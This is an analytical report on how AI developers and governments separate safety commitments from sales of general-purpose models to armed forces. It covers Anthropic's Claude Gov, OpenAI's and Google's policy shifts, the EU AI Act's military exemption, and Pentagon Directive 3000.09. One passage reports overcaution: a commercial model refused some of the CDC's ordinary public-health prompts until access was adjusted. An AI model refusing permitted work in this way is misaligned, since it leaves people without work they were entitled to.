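# Separating AI safety commitments from sales of dual-use AI to military customers

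## What is being separated, and three ways of doing it

AI developers publish promises to limit the harm their models can do, and governments have begun to write similar limits into law. Many of these developers also sell to armed forces, largely the same products they sell to everyone else. Each such sale raises the question of whether the promise applies to the military customer and, if so, in what form. Companies and states have answered differently since 2018, and some of their answers preserve much more of the promise than others.

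Claude, a family of AI models from the US company Anthropic, is a well-documented case. Businesses and private users work with the commercial version. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department of War (called the Department of Defense until President Trump renamed it by executive order in September 2025) has used Claude Gov, a set of models dedicated to national security users. These details are public because the company and the department went to court in 2026, and the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California lists them among the undisputed facts.

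Anthropic protects the commercial version in three ways. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and binds users to a usage policy that sets out what they may not do with the model. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor, which records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see and cannot interrupt anything. Claude Gov also has fewer prohibitions. As of January 2026, the terms for the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare stayed in place throughout. Anthropic cannot enforce either prohibition by technical means or directly see how the department uses the model, so both depend on the contract alone.

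An agency notices when it has the wrong version of a model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners had to adjust its access before the agency could do its ordinary work.

### The terms

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that its developer sells to many kinds of customer. "Dual-use" is an older and broader term. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) applies it to technology suitable for both civilian and military purposes, a definition that also covers lorries. General-purpose models are an extreme case because the buyer decides what the product is for after the sale, by writing a prompt or connecting a tool.

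A safety commitment is a promise by a developer or a state to limit the risks of AI, whether voluntary, contractual or legal. Examples include usage policies and frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published plans that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. Military sales put the most pressure on usage policies, because these concern what the customer does, whereas a frontier safety framework starts from what the model can do, whoever uses it. A red line is a use that a developer says it will not permit for any customer, including a military one.

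Military customers are armed forces, defence ministries and the contractors that buy on their behalf. Intelligence agencies are not always military, but developers tend to group them with armed forces under national security, and several of the policies below do not distinguish between the two.

### Routes of sale

The simplest route is a direct contract. In July 2025 the Department of War's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to integrate AI across the department. A developer with a direct contract can negotiate its limits on use with the organisation that must follow them.

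Models also reach agencies through cloud providers. Anthropic's 2024 announcement *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes two such channels, both run by Amazon Web Services: GovCloud, which meets US government security standards, and a marketplace for the US intelligence community. The agency gets the model inside a computing environment it already trusts, and the cloud company acts as an intermediary between the agency and the developer.

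A developer's model can also reach the military through integrators, the contractors that build it into military products. Federal defence contractors supply the US government with products that contain Claude or that they made with it. Claude Gov reached the Department of War through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and it was these partners that agreed to the department's version of the usage policy. Anthropic's public promise therefore depended in part on companies that were not party to it.

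Open weights involve no sale in the usual sense. The developer publishes the model's trained parameters under a licence, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. This leaves the developer with less power to enforce its rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, for models that the company hosts, warn customers that a violation can lead to suspension or termination of their account. A developer that has released its weights can take a licensee to court if it learns of a breach, but it has no account to close and cannot shut off the licensee's copy of the model.

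### Exempting, carrying over, refusing

Discussions of military AI sales often conflate three different arrangements. A developer or lawmaker can exempt the military customer from a safety commitment, or include the commitment in the sale as a term the customer accepts. The developer can also refuse the sale.

An exemption is a clause that takes military or national security use out of a rule or pledge. It allows the rule to stay strict for everyone else. For example, a company can let an intelligence agency analyse intercepted messages for lawful reasons without weakening its ban on surveillance for all customers. An exemption also lets the government keep its freedom of action while the company keeps the business. However, it removes the limit for the uses it covers without removing the risk behind that limit. If a developer restricts a use because its model makes mistakes there, the model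 makes the same mistakes for a soldier. Exemptions range from a single permitted use to an "any lawful use" clause, a contract term that lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows.

Applying the commitment to the sale keeps a limit in force where a breach could do the most damage. Anthropic's prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare are examples. But the buyer has to agree to the limit, and a buyer with alternatives may refuse. In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that his department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Even if the buyer agrees, someone has to notice a breach, and a supplier without access to classified systems is badly placed to do so.

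A developer can refuse a sale without anyone's consent and without monitoring, and refusing keeps its own work out of uses it objects to. But the developer gives up the revenue and any say in how the armed forces use AI, and refusing does little to stop the use when competitors offer something similar. A company may refuse to sell to a customer at all, or it may refuse only a particular application, such as weapons, while still selling that customer email and translation. Almost all recent refusals by large AI developers have been of the second kind.

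One company can use all three at once. Anthropic exempted foreign intelligence analysis, carried two prohibitions into its military terms, and repeatedly offered to help move Claude off the department's systems if the department decided Anthropic was the wrong vendor. This is one reason people confuse the arrangements. Another is that a developer's public policy is a poor guide to its military terms. In July 2026 the tracking service ConductAtlas recorded in *Prohibition on Weapons Development Including CBRNE* (2026) that OpenAI's public terms still barred customers from developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones. Yet Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that OpenAI had by then agreed to let the US military use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Someone who read only the public terms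 would think OpenAI was refusing, although its military customer had something much closer to an exemption.

Anthropic's pages raise a similar difficulty. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 16 March, gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what selected government bodies may do, and states that all other restrictions remain, including those on malicious cyber operations. But the terms for the Department of War had allowed offensive cyber operations since at least January. Perhaps Anthropic does not count government-authorised operations as malicious, or perhaps the page had not been updated to match the contracts. Either way, an outsider relying on the public text would have underestimated the exemption.

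### From Google's pledge to the contracts of July 2025

The modern history starts with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. Google supplied some of the technology. In April 2018 thousands of its employees signed a petition against the work, and in May dozens resigned, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Google chose not to renew the contract, and on 7 June it published its AI principles.

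Google's commitments ruled out certain uses of AI but not military customers, though they are often remembered as a promise to stay away from the military. Google undertook not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help injure them. It also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In the same document, Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

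Two details in the 2018 text matter for general-purpose models. The first is the test of principal purpose, which works well enough for a guidance system. But injury is not the principal purpose of a model that drafts letters and writes code, even when an officer uses it to rank targets. The words "or implementation" might cover that case, depending on whether they refer to the product or to what one customer does with it. The second detail is a list of factors Google said it would weigh, including whether it was providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer, or developing custom solutions. Google was already treating its responsibility as lighter when the product was generic.

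Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept (2024) was first to report that the second phrase had been removed. The new version barred customers from harming themselves or others, with developing or using weapons as an example. A notice at the top described the rewritten policies as more readable, with added guidance for particular services. The changelog in a later copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) uses nearly the same words, and neither the notice nor the changelog mentions the military.

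An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Army Technology gave a fuller explanation, pointing to cybersecurity work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and saying it had been unclear whether the old ban on "military" use allowed such projects. The rule was badly drafted, so this is a fair point, but the spokesperson also said that OpenAI was "already working with" DARPA, which suggests that the ban had not been stopping such work. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* noted that a spokesperson would not comment when asked whether the new rule against harming others excluded military use in general. The safest reading is that OpenAI stopped refusing military customers as a class but kept, on paper, its refusal of weapons.

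Later in 2024, Anthropic instead left its general policy unchanged and wrote what it called contractual exceptions for selected government agencies. These allowed legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence for purposes such as combating human trafficking, exposing covert influence campaigns and giving early warning of military activity. The bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons remained. The company also tied the exceptions to its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, by restricting them to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier below those that require its stricter safeguards. Anthropic itself judges whether an agency qualifies, and says it considers the model's suitability for the task, the agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to the company, the safeguards against misuse and error, and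 the degree of independent and democratic oversight.

In November 2024 Meta allowed US government agencies working on defence and national security, and the contractors that support them, to use Llama, its family of open-weight models. Llama's acceptable use policy had ruled out military and warfare applications, so this too was an exemption. Meta extended it to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Llama was already free to download, so Meta's exemption, unlike Anthropic's, changed who had permission to use the models but not who had access to them. A foreign army willing to ignore the licence could already use them.

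Google withdrew its pledge in February 2025. *Responsible AI*, Google's post introducing the new principles, says that AI has become a general-purpose technology and that there is a global competition for leadership in it. It calls on democracies to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". The new principles replaced a list of forbidden applications with a commitment to appropriate human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The post does not mention the list's removal, so readers had to compare the two versions or rely on press coverage such as Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025).

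Google's method changed as much as its subject. In 2018 it ruled out weapons outright and applied a balancing test to technologies likely to cause overall harm, asking whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Since 2025 it has weighed every project that way, while still asking whether a customer wants bespoke research or widely available technology. Strictly, none of the three arrangements describes this step, because Google dropped its weapons pledge for all customers instead of exempting the military, which left no pledge to separate from the sale.

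By then developers were building products for military customers as well as permitting military use. On 5 June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the company expected agencies to use it for intelligence analysis, threat assessment, operational support and strategic planning, and that only people working in classified environments had access.

The contracts followed within weeks. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each received an agreement with a ceiling of $200 million, which put four competing suppliers of general-purpose models under direct contract to one defence ministry. Their published positions on weapons ranged from Anthropic's and OpenAI's bans to Google's new balancing test. The department could now compare the four suppliers, and by the spring of 2026 it was insisting on "any lawful use" terms from all of them.

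The sequence gives some support to the view that commercial and political pressure gradually weakens companies' refusals, and the companies' own explanations (clarity, geopolitics, service to elected governments) are compatible with that view. It is weaker evidence that safety commitments themselves weaken under that pressure. Anthropic's 2025 limits applied to a customer with which it had no such business two years earlier.

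### Cars and tanks

Few ordinary AI companies publish military policies, so their views are harder to find out. Bowne's doctoral thesis at Adelaide Law School is one of the few attempts to ask them. He identified 370 US firms whose AI products looked relevant to defence. Of these, 111 completed a survey, and he interviewed people from 15. Eleven interviewees were top executives, including seven chief executives, and the other four were directors or senior managers. Their firms ranged from start-ups with fewer than ten employees to some of the largest technology companies in the world. Three of the firms did no business with the Pentagon, and one did business only with the Pentagon.

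None of the 15 called military use an absolute deal-breaker. Several did distinguish dual-use technology from products meant specifically for combat. An interviewee from a large firm compared the two to cars and tanks, saying that if the department wanted cars, that was fine, but tanks were "probably a different thing". Translation services, computer vision and rugged hardware for running machine learning in the field all counted as dual-use. The interviewee said that if the department then trained a vision model for its own ends and flew it on a drone, that was up to the department.

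On this view, a firm is responsible for what it builds, and the customer is responsible for how it uses the product. Others among the 15 interviewees drew the line elsewhere or saw no need for one. A majority would accept a contract that could have lethal results, but several people from start-ups would be uncomfortable with lethal use even with a human in control. One interviewee worried that a firm whose AI had a part in killing, even indirectly through surveillance, might be shut out of the civilian market.

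In the survey, too, about 65 per cent of respondents agreed at least somewhat that their company was comfortable with the department using its product for lethal purposes, while 11 per cent disagreed and about a quarter took no side. Ethics also mattered less to these firms than business did. Interviewees talked far more about intellectual property and complained about the cost and slowness of defence contracting.

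There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The firms volunteered, and about three-quarters had already performed a contract for the department, so the sample probably included few companies that avoid defence work on principle. Bowne worked for the department and told participants so, and he accepts that this almost certainly affected how freely they spoke. He also limits his findings to the sample.

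The date of the research matters more here. Bowne did it between 2019 and early 2023, when most of these firms sold narrower products, and the comparison with cars and tanks suits such products because a tank's maker knows it has made a tank. A general-purpose model always leaves the developer as a car, and any conversion to military use happens later, in an integrator's software or an analyst's prompt. A developer could therefore follow the large firm's rule exactly and still supply almost any military use. Claude Gov is hard to classify. Anthropic built it for national security customers, which is what the interviewee was wary of, but it is still a general-purpose model and is used mostly for office work.

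## Where AI safety rules and pledges exempt military use

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, divides responsibility between seller and buyer. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a short list of practices, sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and requires transparency for some others. These rules don't apply to an army using an AI system for military purposes, but a company that also sells the same system to civilians must still follow them.

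### The word "exclusively"

The EU AI Act's military exemption is in Article 2(3). Its opening sentence preserves member states' powers over national security, whatever type of body they entrust with the work. The sentence most relevant to sales exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The final sentence exempts systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the Union exclusively for those purposes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, but the military wording in the amended *Article 2* matches the earlier version in *Article 2*, a copy of the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

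*Recital 24* clarifies that the Act does not cover an army's military use of a system, even if the system is also sold to civilians or was made only for them. (A recital explains a law and guides its interpretation but creates no duties of its own.) The word "exclusively", read alone, could suggest otherwise. The company that markets such a system must still comply with the Act. If a military system is later used for civilian purposes, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use, and whoever is using the system must make sure it complies.

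The "exclusively" test applies separately to the seller and the user. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, give the example of a company that offers a system for identifying people at a distance to both police forces and national security bodies. The company must meet the Act's requirements, but an intelligence agency that uses such a system to gather intelligence does not have to.

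The guidelines also specify that the exemption depends on the purpose of the use, regardless of who the user is. A private contractor working for an intelligence agency can qualify, while the Act still covers police work and the activities of Europol and the border agency Frontex. This test is awkward to apply to general-purpose models, because much of what a defence ministry does with one is office work. For example, software that screens job applicants is normally high-risk under the Act. It is unclear whether screening applicants for a civilian post in a defence ministry is a "defence purpose", and the guidelines give no example that settles the question.

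Courts may also narrow the exemption. An analysis on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, dates the wording to the final stages of the negotiations. IViR's abstract of that analysis, *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argues that the exception contravenes earlier EU case law and that a future ruling could bring it back into line. The Court of Justice has held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by adopting a measure in the name of national security. This argument is stronger against the exemption for intelligence agencies than against the one for armed forces, because the recital also bases the military exemption on the EU's common defence policy and on public international law. The Commission's guidelines would not bind the court.

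### Duties on the model itself

So far this concerns AI systems, meaning finished products. The Act regulates general-purpose models separately. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, points out that the distinction was deliberate, since recital 97 calls for the two notions to be "set apart" for legal certainty.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the duties, which have applied since 2 August 2025. A developer must keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it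 can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must also evaluate the model, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce these duties.

The civilian release triggers these duties, and nothing in Article 2(3) removes them if the developer also sells to armed forces.

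It is much harder to say whether the model duties apply to a model built only for armed forces. The military exemption mentions only "AI systems", while two other exemptions in the same article, for scientific research and for testing before release, mention "AI systems or AI models". Lawmakers evidently could have exempted military models too, so on a literal reading the duties apply even to a model with no civilian customers. But the article's opening sentence, on national powers over security, is not limited to systems, and the reasons in recital 24 fit models as well. It would also be odd to leave defence to the member states and then require a developer to report to Brussels on a classified model. The Commission's guidelines have no section on military buyers. The text better supports the literal reading, though a court might well decide that military models are exempt.

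### One model, four buyers

Suppose a developer has trained a language model with more than 10²⁵ operations and wants to supply it in Europe.

When a hospital uses the model, the developer owes every duty that applies to models, including those for systemic risk. Other obligations depend on how the hospital uses it. Drafting letters brings few. If a software firm turns the model into a tool that decides who is entitled to publicly funded healthcare, the tool is high-risk, and the firm becomes its provider because it changed the purpose of a general-purpose product. The firm must meet requirements such as risk management, data governance and human oversight, although the 2026 amendment gave companies longer to do so. The bans also apply, so the hospital may not use the model to infer its employees' emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

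If a defence ministry is a system's only user and uses it only for defence, neither the EU AI Act's bans nor its high-risk requirements apply to the ministry or to the supplier of a system made solely for that purpose. The Act's duties for model developers depend on what the developer delivers. If it delivers a model already on general sale, it must meet those duties anyway. If it delivers a special model with no other customer, the duties depend on whether the military exemption for "systems" also covers "models", which is uncertain. If the special model comes from the same training run as the public one, the Commission might treat the two as one model.

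A developer would have a weak argument that a private delivery to one ministry does not place a model on the market, because the Act defines making a product available as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, which fits a paid contract. Delivering the model inside the developer's own application normally counts as placing it on the market too, according to the European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, treats it as an open question how far the Act applies to models that never leave their developer, but a model delivered to a ministry is not in that category.

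The Spanish company Indra aims its IndraMind product at critical defence operations and at modernising civil infrastructure, as Besliu (2026) reports in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. A contractor that markets one system for both purposes must make it comply with the Act, though an army's own use of it is exempt. The developer of the underlying model must give the contractor enough documentation to build on it. If the contractor retrains the model heavily, it can take on a model developer's duties itself. The Commission's threshold for this is more than a third of the original training compute, according to *Navigating the AI Act*, a guide by the consultancy BDO.

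The contractor could also sell a separate defence edition and claim the exemption for it. It is uncertain how different that edition must be. The phrase "with or without modification" suggests that even an identical product could qualify if the contractor markets it solely for defence, but selling one product under two labels would invite a dispute. The law firm Lutz Abel's article *IT-related legal challenges for defense companies with dual-use products* warns that many defence companies overestimate such exemptions. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, also has an "exclusively" test, but that test depends on what the manufacturer developed or modified the product for. An ordinary commercial product used by an army can therefore remain subject to the Cyber Resilience Act while the army's use of it falls outside the AI Act.

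A developer that releases open weights has no particular buyer, so it cannot say that it released the model exclusively for military purposes. Developers of free and open-source models can skip the documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. A model with systemic risk gets no such relief, so in this example every model duty remains. An army that downloads the weights may use them for military purposes outside the Act. For smaller models, a developer whose licence forbids military use might lose its relief from the documentation duties, because the Act describes open-source software as something people can freely use, modify and redistribute.

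In all four cases, the model duties cover how the developer documents, tests and secures its product, and none restricts what an army does with it. The AI Office could therefore receive a careful evaluation of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks but have no power over an army that uses the model to carry one out.

### Defence and security in the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty requires states to keep AI in public authorities and private companies consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, although each state may choose how to meet the obligation for companies.

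Article 3 treats national security and national defence differently. A state "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. The state may still choose to apply the convention to them. The article excludes all matters relating to national defence, with no option to apply the convention and no such understanding.

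The two clauses could produce different results for the same model. If an intelligence service uses it to search intercepted messages for terrorist plots, the convention's conditions apply. If an army uses it to choose targets, they do not, although human rights law and the laws of war still apply independently. It is unclear which clause covers a military intelligence agency. The treaty also has no equivalent of the EU's "exclusively", so it gives no rule for a product used for both exempt and non-exempt purposes.

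The convention excludes defence because the Council of Europe has no competence over it, a reason that has little to do with risk. In its proposal for the EU to conclude the convention, the European Commission (2025) explains that defence is outside its scope "in line with the Statute of the Council of Europe", the organisation's founding treaty.

### Two tracks at the United Nations

At the United Nations, the military exemption applies to whole institutions as well as to resolutions. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI without a vote. The resolution covers only AI systems in the non-military domain. In August 2025 resolution 79/325 set up an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, both limited to the non-military domain.

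The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, handles military AI. In Resolution 79/239 of December 2024, on AI in the military domain, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to such systems and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The resolution created no body comparable to the scientific panel. A separate expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons deals with autonomous weapons.

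Handling civilian and military AI separately lets states that disagree about weapons work together on schools and hospitals, which is probably why the civilian resolution could pass by consensus. It also means that different diplomats deal with the civilian and military uses of the same general-purpose model. The scientific panel can study what a model can do, but its mandate excludes how an army uses it.

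### Company pledges and US state laws

The main international pledge by AI companies has no military exemption. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The text does not mention armed forces, so taken literally, it covers models for defence ministries too.

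It is hard to verify whether companies keep their safety commitments when they sell to the military. Under the Seoul text, companies may withhold details from the public where disclosure would increase risk, but should share more with trusted parties such as their home governments. For a classified Pentagon model, the home government is also the customer, so it has good access to information but also an interest in the sale.

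The 2025 frontier safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which the companies wrote partly to fulfil this pledge, likewise contained no general exemption for military customers but left room for one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten, allowed versions with reduced safeguards for "trusted users" if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed access for trusted users among its possible safeguards. Google DeepMind promised to review its safety case before external launches once a model reached a critical capability level. Such launches could include delivery to a ministry, although the framework did not mention one.

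Whether a government-only model keeps its civilian safeguards depends largely on whether the developer trusts the customer, and a company can hardly say it distrusts its own government. The clauses on trusted users have a sensible purpose, since a laboratory defending against biological weapons may need answers that nobody else should get. But they are in effect exemptions, and the public cannot see how a company has applied them.

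California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of frontier models, has a more explicit exemption. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. As Pistillo notes, these include risks from developers' internal use of their models, so the law also covers models that are not on the open market. However, its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A developer must therefore still plan for a criminal misusing its model to build a weapon, but it need not treat lawful Pentagon operations as a catastrophic risk. Like an "any lawful use" clause, the exclusion depends on whether the activity is lawful. It covers only the US federal government, so it does not apply to sales to the British or Japanese armed forces.

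The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 exempted universities doing academic research but had no clause for federal or military customers. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, so California's definitions are likely to influence how both states treat sales to the Pentagon.

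### How common the exemptions are

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI safety rules and pledges that exempt military use. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) come closest to a broad survey in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They examined laws, guidance and strategies from places that regulate AI but host no frontier developer, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the EU. They report that military exemptions like the EU's "recur across the sample", but give no number because they left defence and national security out of the study.

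The researchers had a good reason to leave out military rules. For civilian rules, they searched each jurisdiction's official sources and asked an outside expert to check the result, so they could record that a rule was absent. But governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents. An outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether a country has a secret rule or no rule, so any count would be incomplete and nobody could correct it.

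The civilian findings help to show how much protection a military exemption removes. Only 22 per cent of the provisions in the sample are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions studied outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, so a military exemption removes rather little in most of them. The study also found nearly four times as many prohibitions on uses of AI as on AI capabilities. This second finding matters more for military sales, because a ban on a use no longer applies once the law exempts the user, whereas a limit on what a developer may build would still protect the public if an army were among its customers.

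### The case for exemptions and the case against

Governments defend the exemptions mainly on grounds of sovereignty. Finabel (2026), an organisation that promotes cooperation between European armies, notes that the EU treaties leave the protection of territory and national security to the member states. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act adds that international law is the better framework for lethal force. Inspecting military AI would also require giving a safety regulator access to secret capabilities, and publishing the results could show an enemy where a system fails. Without an exemption, some governments would probably have refused the civilian rules altogether.

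Critics reply that the exemption covers the uses where mistakes do the most harm. Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, told Besliu that military AI remains "largely outside regulation" while the line between it and civilian AI is blurring. He also said that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems, but this overstates the gap, since recital 24 and the Commission's guidelines both deal with them. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi raised a harder problem, which is that regulators who first see a military system when it enters civilian use are too late to examine fully how its makers collected the data and trained the model.

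Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputed that military AI lacks governance, arguing that defence procurement, certification and operational standards are mandatory in practice. He is right that an exemption from the AI Act does not leave an army without rules. But procurement standards mainly protect the buyer, by ensuring that the product works as ordered. They offer less protection to a civilian whom the product wrongly identifies as a target. No single EU institution tracks what happens to AI systems from the European Defence Fund after a project ends, which Gambula attributes to constitutional limits and national sovereignty.

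Of these arguments, the one from treaty competence is the strongest legally but the weakest as policy. It explains why the Council of Europe could not regulate armies, but not why armies should go unregulated. The need for secrecy justifies withholding test results and capabilities from the public, but it is a poor reason for hiding the rules themselves. The United States publishes some of its rules, including DoD Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons.

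## The military's own rules for AI

An army exempt from civilian AI rules must still obey the law of armed conflict. It has to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. These duties come from treaties and custom, so no single government can repeal them, but they are not specific to AI. Most AI-specific rules are in policy documents that presidents and defence ministries write for their own staff and can change.

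### Directive 3000.09

DoD Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012. The department last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive binds the department's staff but does not directly apply to suppliers.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, meaning a person. The definition depends on what the weapon can do, so a ship's gun that can pick out and shoot down incoming missiles by itself is autonomous even if a sailor is watching and can stop it. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected, and include missiles that home in on the target after launch.

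Both kinds of weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government said the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. It added that judgment means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't have to mean manual control.

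This standard does not generally require a person to approve each strike. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search a stretch of coast for an hour and destroy any enemy radar it finds. The commander has judged the place, the time and the type of target, but nobody approves the attack on a particular radar. The directive permits such a weapon if it passes the required reviews. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the policy does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in department policy. It predates the 2023 revision, which did not add a requirement for a human in the loop.

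In June 2026 a department official told the news site NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may be how US forces currently use their weapons, but the directive doesn't require a person to approve every strike. A supplier that wants this requirement can't get it simply by asking the department to follow its own directive.

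### The senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development starts, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the proposal. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and that the weapon will stay within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or request instructions. The project also needs a plan for realistic testing and a preliminary legal review.

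The second review comes before the armed forces field the weapon, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research as a reviewer. By this stage the officials should have test results. They also check whether operators have had suitable training and have a clear way to switch the weapon on and off.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack, where a person would be too slow to approve each shot, and systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities at all. This is a large gap for general-purpose models, because writing and running code is one of the things they do best.

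The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide applicants, but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The directive is best understood as an approval process that makes senior people answer for a decision without ruling out any outcome in advance.

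Most military work with general-purpose models never reaches senior review. A language model that summarises intelligence or ranks possible targets for an analyst is not itself a weapon. If an integrator builds the model into a weapon that attacks only targets an operator has chosen, that weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, even if the model strongly influenced the operator's choice. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system.

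### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the secretary of war to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The annual review is well justified, since AI changed greatly in the more than ten years between the directive's first version and its 2023 revision. But it also gives each administration a regular opportunity to loosen the rules.

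Lawyers disagreed about how much should change. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically alter the American approach to AI in war. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions within the existing structure, because officials and commentators were using terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

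The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without publishing it. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, but it may no longer be in force.

### Weaker guidance inside the Pentagon

Directive 3000.09 has more authority than most of the department's AI guidance. A 2021 memo set out six tenets of responsible AI, which call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the projects told the GAO that their project's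 requirements did not align with the tenets. Three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment.

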